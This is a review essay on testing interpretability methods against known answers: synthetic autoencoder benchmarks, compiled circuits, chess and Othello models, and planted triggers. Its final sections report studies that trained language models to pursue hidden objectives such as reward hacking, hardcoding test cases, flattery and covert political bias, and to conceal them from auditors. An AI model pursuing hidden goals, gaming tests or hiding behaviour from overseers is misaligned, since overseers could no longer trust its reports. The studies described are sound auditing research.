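where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 activations. The formula gives practically no dead entries at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% because half of the entries point away from the average. In designs with a limit on active entries, still more die because the same few entries win every time.

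To test the mechanism, Simon and colleagues generated activations with one dominant dimension and changed γ. The number of dead entries rose with γ, close to the predicted curve. Across 454 combinations of a real network and one of its layers, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the number of entries dead at the start of training, one for each of the two ways in which entries die (1 would mean a perfect match). Subtracting the average activation first reduced dead entries on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5% at the start of training. The controlled experiment isolated γ from the other differences between a language model and a protein model, and the real networks then behaved as the experiment predicted. These results concern how autoencoders train, however, and a dictionary in which every entry fires may still contain the wrong directions.

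### When the toy is itself a trained network

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the directions and generated activations from them without training a network. Some other methods can only be tested on a network. Parameter decomposition, for example, is meant to split a network's weights into parts that each do one job, so testing it requires weights with known jobs. Braun and colleagues built a small model for this purpose in 2025. They knew exactly which features went in and what the network should compute, and it seemed reasonable to infer what the network did in between.

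The model receives 100 inputs, almost all zero at any time, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. A residual connection carries the inputs directly to the output, so a layer of 50 neurons only has to supply the ReLU terms. Each neuron computes one ReLU, so the obvious solution computes 50 of the terms exactly and ignores the other 50. If active inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, ignoring a ReLU term gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of them gives 1/12 ≈ 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike. It seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

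*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the advantage to the residual connection. In Braun and colleagues' model, the inputs pass through a fixed random matrix into a larger space and back again. Because the random directions are not exactly at right angles, each input leaks slightly into the outputs for the others. The 50 neurons therefore have to fit

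yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the matrix M describes the leakage. M was meant to be harmless, and Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection helped training without causing the gain.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the advantage grows with the size of M and disappears without it. The network's neurons also line up mostly with M's 50 most important directions, as if the network were using its limited capacity to correct the leakage. To check whether M had only helped the network find a good solution, the team trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious solution. The team could not fully explain how the network works, but the model was not a reliable example of computation in superposition.

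The critics had shown only that this particular setup failed. Another group later removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Errors of 1 on one input and 0 on another add up to 1 under either rule, while errors of 0.8 on both add up to 1.28 when squared but only 0.82 when raised to the fourth power. Training with squared errors still produced the obvious solution. The network trained on the fourth power used 50 neurons to handle all 100 inputs about equally well, and it had no leakage to exploit.

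The group then worked out how the network did this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, like a code word, which the output weights decode. They tested this by moving the neuron activations caused by one input onto another input's neurons, which made the network produce the second input's output. A description with three adjustable numbers, plus the list of code words, came within about 13% of the trained network's loss. They plan to use the network as a known answer for testing parameter decomposition.

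The three numbers don't explain the remaining 13%, and the group does not fully understand why the weights within a code word differ. So if a parameter decomposition doesn't match the code-word description, the decomposition might be wrong, or it might capture something the description leaves out. In SynthSAEBench, the generating formula would settle the question. Here the correct answer comes from interpreting a trained network, so someone has to check that interpretation first.

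## Whether results on constructed models hold for trained ones

Researchers test methods on constructed models because they want to use those methods on trained networks. Suppose a circuit-finding method does well on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. To trust its results on a language model, we have to assume that the language model resembles InterpBench's networks in whatever ways affect the method's accuracy, such as how many components share a function. Checking that assumption seems to require much of the information about the language model's internals that we wanted the method to find.

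A method that swaps one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose a network has to output its input x. Component A passes on x, and a later component B reads A's output and adds whatever is missing, x − A. Normally A is x and B is 0 on every input. If a researcher gives A the value it has on another input, s, then B becomes x − s and the output is still x. Swapping B alone changes nothing either, because its value on the other input is also 0. Swapping both, however, turns the output into s.

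A method that fails when a network contains backup components could still score perfectly on InterpBench. The benchmark trains each network to match a program whose output changes when a variable's value is swapped, so training penalises a network in which a backup keeps the output the same. We would need to know an ordinarily trained network's circuit to know whether it contains such backups.

There is some evidence that real networks differ from InterpBench's in this way. In the model that InterpBench trains on the indirect object identification task (IOI), swapping a typical component of the circuit changes the output 99% of the time. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping a component of the published IOI circuit changes the output only 2.8% of the time on average. They suggest that GPT-2 small spreads the work out more or has more redundancy. (The comparison is uneven,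 because each step of the program occupies a whole layer of the InterpBench model, while the published GPT-2 circuit consists of single attention heads.)

Whoever constructs a model chooses its structure, and that choice can favour methods that assume the same one. SynthSAEBench generates activations by adding up directions, which is how sparse autoencoders assume activations are formed. InterpBench trains each network to run one short program, so there is always a small circuit to find.

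A method can also have an advantage because its settings match the benchmark's. SynthSAEBench has 128 features at the top of its hierarchy and 512, 2,048 and 8,192 at the three levels below. The Matryoshka autoencoders, which had the best recovery scores, learned their dictionaries in nested groups of the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 entries. The first three sizes match, though this may be a coincidence, since steps of four are convenient for both. The Matryoshka autoencoders also kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso switched to a deeper hierarchy with two children per parent, although the first group still had as many entries as the hierarchy had roots.

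### The reply that failure still counts

The teams behind InterpBench and SynthSAEBench reply that a method that fails on their constructed models is unlikely to work on language models, because they take the constructed models to be easier. This argument concerns failure more than success. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find accurate circuits in its networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. SynthSAEBench is called a lower-bound test for the same reason.

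Neither team claims that success on a constructed model is enough to show that a method works on trained ones. Gupta and colleagues warn that results on small networks that each perform a single task may not hold for larger ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want researchers to confirm promising designs on language models. The reply therefore concedes that success may not carry over. To count failure against a method, it needs only the weaker assumption that the constructed model poses no difficulty that a trained network lacks.

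That assumption determines how much a failure is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we give a method a 50% chance of working on trained networks, and that 60% of methods that don't work would fail the constructed test. If a working method never failed the test, a failure would bring the 50% down to zero. If 40% of working methods also failed, because of some quirk of the construction, a failure would bring it down only to

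0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%.

Success would raise the 50% to 71% in the first case and 60% in the second. Calling a benchmark a lower bound means claiming that we are in the first case.

### Failures that come from the construction

InterpBench gives one reason to doubt this claim. Its networks have very small gradients, which may have worsened the results of subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching (EAP). Gupta and colleagues suspect the gradients were small because they trained every network until it passed all the swapping tests on the validation data.

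EAP estimates the effect of swapping an edge as the change in activation times the slope of the network's score. This works badly where the score is nearly flat. Suppose the score is the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is how far the right answer leads the wrong one, and a swap takes g from 10 to −10. The loss rises by 10, but the slope at g = 10 has a size of only 0.000045, so EAP estimates a rise of 20 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.0009. The integrated-gradients version averages the slope at five evenly spaced points between 10 and −10. That average has a size of 0.5, so the estimate is 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is exactly right.

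Small gradients hurt plain EAP's ranking of edges when they shrink the estimates for some edges or inputs more than others. Shrinking every edge's estimate equally would do no harm, because the benchmark scores only the order of the edges. A language model that is very confident of its answers will also have small gradients in places, so we can't tell from InterpBench alone whether plain EAP's poor result is a quirk of the benchmark.

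In *MIB*, a later benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit-finding methods on four language models and one constructed network, which they trained on the IOI task by closely following InterpBench's recipe. On the constructed network, plain EAP scored 0.73, and its two integrated-gradients versions scored 0.71 and 0.81. Plain EAP was therefore not clearly worse, although it had come last on InterpBench, possibly because the two teams measured slopes of different quantities. Gupta and colleagues used a loss like the one above for programs that output categories, while Mueller and colleagues used the lead g itself, which does not flatten when the network is confident. If so, part of EAP's failure on InterpBench came from how Gupta's team applied the method.

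EAP approximates an exact method that swaps each edge in turn and measures the true effect. On the constructed network, the exact method scored 0.28, while random scores got 0.44 and a perfect method would get 1. On GPT-2 small, it beat every other method on the same task. Using the constructed network as a minimum test would therefore have ruled out the method that did best on GPT-2 small.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have done poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also suggest that the effects of single swaps may not predict the effect of many swaps at once. Too few examples would add noise, but noise alone should pull a ranking's score towards ½, not far below it, so there may be another cause.

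SynthSAEBench may also be harder than a language model in some respects. If N random directions share D dimensions, the overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour is typically about

√(2 ln N / D).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print the formula without the 2, but their own figures fit the version with it. That version gives an overlap of 0.16 for the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, close to the measured 0.15, and 0.10 for ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions. They acknowledge that the benchmark's overlap is well above what trillions of features would produce in a modern large model. An autoencoder that fails on SynthSAEBench because of this overlap might therefore do better on a larger language model.

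The benchmark also spaces its directions without regard to which features occur together. In the triangle from the first section, overlap caused errors only when two features were on at once. A network can therefore reduce its errors during training by putting features that often occur together at right angles and letting features that never occur together overlap. If language models do this, their features will be easier to separate than SynthSAEBench's, even with the same average overlap.

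These points weaken the lower-bound argument but don't refute it. Autoencoders fall short of probes on both SynthSAEBench and language models. It seems fair to treat a failure on SynthSAEBench as a reason to look for a flaw in the design, but not as proof that the design will fail on every real network.

### How alike the constructed networks are

Researchers can compare some properties of two networks without knowing how either one works. Gupta and colleagues compared constructed networks with small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. First, they compared the distribution of weights in one matrix of the constructed and ordinary frac_prevs networks. Then they ran ACDC on both kinds of network at many thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and calculated the correlation between the accuracies that remained.

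| Network | Distance of its weights from the ordinary network's (0 = same distribution) | Correlation with the ordinary network under ACDC (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with the strict loss, as in InterpBench | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained without the strict loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The strictly trained networks resemble ordinary ones much more than the compiled networks do. The networks trained without the strict loss come slightly closer still on both measures, but their answer key is wrong because components outside the intended circuit affect the output. Gupta and colleagues consider this last difference too small to support any substantial claim, and the second column averages only five programs. They suggest that the networks trained without the strict loss match better because nothing restricts the components outside the circuit. If so, making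 the answer key more reliable may make the networks slightly less realistic.

Both checks are limited. The first compares distributions of weights, which stay the same when a matrix's entries are shuffled, even though shuffling destroys whatever the matrix computes. The second depends on ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark was built to judge. The ordinary networks in these comparisons are also tiny transformers trained on the same short programs, so the comparisons don't show that the constructed models resemble language models that do thousands of things at once.

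Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked how closely SynthSAEBench resembles language models by comparing how autoencoders behave on its artificial activations with earlier findings on those models. They list five findings that the benchmark reproduces, and conclude that performance on it transfers to real language models. A match is weaker evidence for this conclusion if we would have expected it even without such transfer.

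| Earlier finding on language models | Would we expect it anyway? |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka autoencoders do well on practical tests despite poor reconstruction | No, but it depends on how the team trains them |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct best but do poorly on practical tests | No, this is the most surprising match |
| Probes detect features better than autoencoders do | Yes, because probes learn from the correct labels |
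| Allowing more active entries catches more true occurrences and causes more false alarms | Yes, almost any detector behaves this way |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | Partly, because both keep only strengths above a cut-off |

Researchers had reported all five findings before the benchmark existed, and Chanin had worked on the studies behind two of them. SynthSAEBench includes hierarchy and correlation because earlier work, some of it by the same pair, had shown that both cause problems for autoencoders. Reproducing these problems is therefore a weaker test of the benchmark than predicting something new.

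The match between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is weaker still, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings to improve its results on artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran both designs with about 20 active entries, JumpReLU recovered the features noticeably better.

The matches between the benchmark and language models don't depend on one lucky choice of settings, since Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit generally kept their leads when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the benchmark's properties one at a time. But if the same pattern appears under almost any settings, seeing it in language models doesn't help identify which settings resemble them.

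The pair acknowledge that the objection from the start of this section applies to their own benchmark. They write that they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They consider the most important limitation to be "unknown unknowns", things that happen in real networks and that nobody has thought to model. The lower-bound argument covers these only if they all make language models harder for autoencoders.

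They also suggest using the comparison in the other direction. Researchers could build several artificial sources of activations, each based on a different idea of how networks represent features. For example, some features may lie on curved surfaces instead of straight lines. Researchers could then see which source makes autoencoders behave most as they do on language models. This works only if autoencoders behave differently on different sources. The trade-off between catches and false alarms would appear with every source, but the odd behaviour of Matching Pursuit might appear with only some.

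### Whether rankings agree across benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from running the same methods on both a constructed network and trained ones, as Mueller and colleagues did for the IOI task. For the constructed network, they report edge AUROC, the score InterpBench uses. They report circuit-model distance for the trained language models, which have no known circuit. This distance is near 0 when the circuits a method proposes reproduce the network's behaviour with everything else ablated.

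| Method | Constructed network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Swapping each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, replacing activations with learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
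| EAP with integrated gradients, averaged along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, averaged along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
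| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The best method on the constructed network, EAP with gradients averaged along the activations, is also at or near the top on all four language models. The other methods rank differently on the constructed network than on the language models. Information flow routes, which scores an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next component's input, does well on the constructed network, where it ties with a version of EAP, but does worse than random scores on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

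A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Over the ten methods (leaving out random scores), the constructed network's order has a correlation of about 0.65 with Qwen-2.5's and about −0.03 with GPT-2's. The second figure rises to about 0.35 if we also leave out the method that swaps each edge in turn. The two trained networks agree only moderately with each other, at about 0.47. So the constructed network's order predicts Qwen's better than GPT-2's order does, but it fails to predict GPT-2's.

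These correlations are rough because they cover only ten methods, half of them versions of EAP, and only one constructed network. With ten methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The columns also measure different things, so a disagreement could mean that the networks differ or that circuit-model distance doesn't track the truth. The second possibility is serious because, on InterpBench, ablating everything outside a correct circuit sometimes destroyed most of the network's accuracy.

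ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing on InterpBench is similarly ambiguous. The earlier comparison that found them about equal included only a few tasks and some doubtful circuits, so it might have missed a real difference. But the lead might hold only for small networks that run short programs.

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled and strictly trained versions of their programs. The two versions of each program have the same circuit, but ACDC's edge score was at least as high on the compiled version in all but five cases. A method's score can therefore depend on whether a network was compiled or trained, even when the correct answer is the same.

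The two teams' opposite rankings of Matryoshka on SynthSAEBench show how much researchers' choices matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term to revive unused entries, which improved Matryoshka's results, most of all when few entries could be active. They tested 15 to 45 active entries. Korznikov and colleagues trained with about 20 and about 100, so only their first setting falls within that range.

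The dictionaries probably differed in size as well. With 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, each entry must represent four features on average. An entry equally close to four directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of ½ with each, so even an ideal dictionary could not average much above 0.5 over all the features. Korznikov and colleagues reported 0.83 for the TopK design, so they presumably used a larger dictionary or averaged over only some of the features. If so, they removed a difficulty that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had included on purpose, and the two rankings compare the designs on different tasks. Matryoshka also did well in earlier tests on language models, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, but those tests had no known features to check against.

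### Planting one answer in several ways

If a method's score doesn't carry over between two constructed models with the same known answer, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a trained network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether scores carry over between model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have some odd behaviour. The known answer is the planted behaviour, which gives much less information than a full circuit would.

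Researchers planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they trained a small open language model in seven ways. They trained some variants on example conversations, some on documents describing the behaviour, and others on pairs of better and worse answers. For some variants, they mixed unrelated text into the data. For the most realistic variant, they worked the behaviour into the data that the model's developers had used for one stage of its original training.

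A model that shows its behaviour more often might be easier to explain for that reason alone. The team therefore adjusted the amount of training until the variants showed the behaviour about equally often. All but a few had rates within six percentage points of the most realistic variant's. The team also trained other models to imitate the variants' outputs.

The methods' scores still varied widely. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time in the ordinary variants and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. In the most realistic variant, it did so 10.8% of the time. The training method that made a behaviour easiest to find varied with the behaviour, the interpretability method and the language model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation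 in training is unlikely to explain these differences, although the team could check this only for the cake-baking behaviour.

Mixing in unrelated text, which is supposed to make a model organism more realistic, had no consistent effect on the oracle's score. Of eight comparisons, the score fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual variants may be easy to explain because their training data have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the activations. An imitator learns from ordinary-looking text, so it doesn't pick up those traces. If they are right, a method can succeed on a model organism by detecting the traces, and that success would not carry over to a behaviour that arose without such data. Their models were small and the behaviours simple, so the size of the effect in larger models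 is unknown.

### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test of transfer would start by using the same score on constructed and trained networks. On a constructed network, researchers can calculate both circuit-model distance and the true AUROC, and check whether they rank the methods in the same order. If they don't, circuit-model distance is a poor substitute for the truth even where we can check it, and a different ranking on trained networks tells us little about transfer.

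For the test, researchers would also need to construct each known answer in several ways, as in the work on model organisms. The versions should differ in some property that researchers can measure in trained networks without knowing how those networks work. Simon and colleagues came close to this when they used the size of the average activation to predict dead entries in autoencoders, first on artificial data and then on real networks.

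Crowding could play the same role for Matching Pursuit, whose reconstruction improved as crowding increased on SynthSAEBench. If that happened because the encoder exploits chance overlaps between features, its lead in reconstruction should shrink in language models with more dimensions. The number of features in those models is unknown, but it has little effect on this prediction because overlap depends on that number only through its logarithm. Going from a million to a billion features in 2,000 dimensions raises the overlap from 0.12 to 0.14, while doubling the dimensions lowers it by 29%. Researchers could write down the prediction before training any autoencoders on the language models, which they couldn't do for the five matches. The estimate assumes that a network's features overlap about as much as random directions would.

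The test should include many methods of different types, and some that are known to be bad. With ten methods, half of them closely related, the test can detect agreement between two rankings only if it is very strong.

This kind of test covers only properties that researchers can measure in any network, such as the number of dead entries and the quality of reconstruction. Testing whether an explanation is correct requires trained networks in which someone has established at least part of the correct answer without using the method under test.

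## Trained networks in which part of the answer is known

Researchers know part of the correct answer for several kinds of network. They train a network in the ordinary way, or add one thing to an ordinary network, and know one fact about it from another source.

| Network | What researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the moves of board games | The position on the board after every move | How the network encodes that position |
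| GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with a name | The names in each sentence and their order | Whether the network divides up the sentence in the same way |
| Image classifier with a planted trigger | The pattern that changes the network's answer | Which part of the pattern the network detects, and how |
| Language model fine-tuned to have an odd behaviour | The behaviour and the data that taught it | How the weights produce the behaviour |

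### Chess and Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, even though Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. A later network, trained on 16 million human chess games, predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

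Replaying a game's moves shows where every piece stands. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this to test sparse autoencoders on the chess and Othello networks. They listed properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. To measure coverage, they found the dictionary entry that best detects each property and averaged those entries' F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they kept every entry that correctly indicated some property at least 95% of the time on one set of games, used those entries to predict the whole board in other games, and took the F1 score of the predictions.

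| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained with the correct boards | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that nearly the whole board can be read linearly from the activations. The autoencoders recover most of it, but often without a single entry for each piece. Suppose ten entries each fire in a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the coverage for this property is only 0.18, even though one of the ten fires whenever the knight is there.

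It is hard to tell whether low coverage is the autoencoder's fault. The network may represent common arrangements of pieces as single features, in which case the entries would be right and the list of properties would be a poor guide to the network. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with one such mismatch. Their entries typically described the board relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". An entry for "the player to move has a disc on c4" would match the property "white has a disc on c4" only on white's turns, even if it described the network accurately. The team therefore used only activations from just before white's moves, where the two descriptions agree. They knew to do this because earlier work had found the same encoding. Without that finding, the low scores would have looked like a failure of the autoencoders.

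Dictionaries with 8,192 entries did no better than dictionaries with 4,096 on the usual proxy metrics, but they did better on coverage and reconstruction, which are measured against the known board.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves and that the scores apply only to these games. The results also may not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more dictionary features are active at once in an Othello network than in language models. In some late layers, the average number of active features was close to 128, the number of dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are designed for activations with few active features, so a board with many pieces may be an unusually bad case for them.

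### A reference dictionary for one language task

Ordinary text has no board to replay, but in a narrow enough task researchers can list what matters in each sentence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should complete it (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. They then built a dictionary directly from these labels. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

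u(Mary) = average activation over sentences whose answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences.

The attributes vary independently in the dataset, so the effects of the other name and the order average out. Adding the three directions for a sentence to the overall average should then give approximately that sentence's activation.

To test the dictionary, the team edited activations by subtracting u(Mary) and adding the direction for another name. They then compared the network's prediction with its prediction when given the activation from a real sentence with that other name. The predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. This shows that at least one small set of directions can control the network on this task, which makes the dictionary a useful reference standard.

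Sparse autoencoders did worse than the reference dictionary, which needs only a single swap of entries. Those trained on sentences from the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they needed to change more entries. Those trained on general web text often needed to change 32 or more, and did about as well as autoencoders trained on the task with their dictionary entries frozen at random directions. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so better ones may exist.

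The reference also helped explain one failure. In one attention head, both names affect the output about equally, but the autoencoders learned many entries for the answer and few for the repeated name. The directions for the answer were slightly longer. When the team subtracted part of these directions from the activations, the autoencoders learned more entries for the repeated name. Without the reference, a researcher could easily have concluded that the head does not use that name.

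The method first needs a good list of attributes, and Makelov and colleagues found this choice crucial. They took theirs from the published IOI circuit. They note that a useful dictionary might divide the sentence into different attributes, so they designed the editing test to work whatever a dictionary's entries mean. A dictionary that uses other attributes can therefore pass if it controls the network well.

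### Image classifiers with a planted trigger

A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a network give a particular wrong answer. To plant one, researchers add the pattern to a few training images and relabel them with that answer. For example, a network might learn to label any photograph with a yellow square as a tench, a kind of fish. If adding the square changes the answer to "tench", the network must be using at least some of the square, whereas a network trained on artificial data may ignore a clue planted there.

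In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested whether seven attribution methods highlighted them. They drew a box around the most highlighted region and measured its overlap with the trigger as the area the two shared divided by the area they covered together. They also replaced the contents of the box with the original pixels and counted how often the network returned to the correct label.

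The two scores often disagree. On triggers of different shapes placed in the corner of the image, LIME's overlap was below 0.2 for all three types of network, but restoring its box corrected every test image. If a box contains the whole trigger and the overlap is 0.18, the box is more than five times as large as the trigger. Restoring a large box removes the trigger along with much else, and a method that highlighted the entire picture would get a perfect correction score. (Lin and colleagues also count the pixels that still differ after the correction, but a box that is too large does well on that as well.)

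Lin and colleagues conclude that only one method, LIME, can reveal the entire trigger, but their figures are less clear. Over the 18 networks with a single trigger, LIME's average overlap was 0.43, compared with 0.51 for guided Grad-CAM, a gradient method. No method was best for every network.

They also found that restoring almost all of a trigger sometimes failed to correct the label, because the few remaining pixels were enough to cause the mistake. A method that correctly highlighted only a sufficient part of the trigger would therefore get a low overlap score, as happened with the planted patterns in graph networks. The trigger's position shows where the cause lies, but not which pixels the network uses.

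*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a method can help a person discover a trigger they don't know about. The researchers planted 12 triggers in one image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain; and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The patches and styles changed the label in 82% to 100% of test images, but the objects did so in only 31% to 43%, so the planted answer doesn't always match the network's behavior.

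When Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger patch, most struggled to beat an edge detector, which never uses the network. A pasted patch tends to have strong edges, so a heatmap can highlight it without reflecting how the network works. Attribution also requires an image that already contains the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have.

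The team therefore tested nine methods that generate images to provoke the wrong label. They showed the images for each method to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, a list an engineer would not have. The best methods did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time, and none worked for styles.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants set a new record on this benchmark, but that helping people diagnose triggers reliably was still difficult. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the third-place entry, which also identified all four of the competition's secret triggers. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the pattern and the label, so real faults may be much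 harder to find.

### Language models with a hidden behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to language models in an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

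One game with four teams is weak evidence about which tools helped. The teams can't play again once they know the answer, and a different team might do better or worse with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language-model agent instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or arguing against AI regulation.

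The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. The models then often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. Half of the models learned only from examples of answers that hid the behaviour. The other half were also penalised for answers that revealed it, which worked better.

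The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. One gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another has it write the user's next message, and a third fixes the first words of its reply. These tools did not improve the agent's results when it used them on its own, partly because it rarely used them well. When a second language model generated many varied inputs for each tool, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. For example, one behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent almost never found this with chat alone, and no interpretability tool helped.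 But when the model wrote users' messages, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

The five interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations), and the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into predictions of the next word. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the model:

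| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success from interpretability tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Examples | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

Activation oracles and one kind of steering helped most, and each did better than chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards "honesty" did harm because the steered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall.

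Sparse autoencoders did help with one model that argued against AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, because active entries about regulation and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask. But this was one of the 12 models, out of 56, on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools. Those 12 included six of the 14 models in the one group where interpretability tools clearly helped, so some of the gain may come from tuning the tools on those models.

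The agent can also cause a low success rate. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder's entries pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was directly relevant, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The benchmark therefore measures a tool together with the agent using it, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

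### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that training a model on one narrow subject leaves a trace that ordinary training would not. They subtracted the original model's activations from each fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the differences. For example, if fine-tuning adds (1, 2) to a two-dimensional activation on half the texts and (−1, 2) on the other half, the average difference is (0, 2), the part of the change that is the same for every text.

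If the model represented the training subject only when it was relevant, this average should contain little information about it. But when researchers turned the average into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the subject. When they added the average to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text resembling a baking manual.

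They then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it describe the training of 33 models. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them after sending five prompts to each pair of models, and for 82% after sending none. An agent without the results identified the subject at that level for only 39%, with 50 prompts. Models with broader chat training showed little or no such trace.

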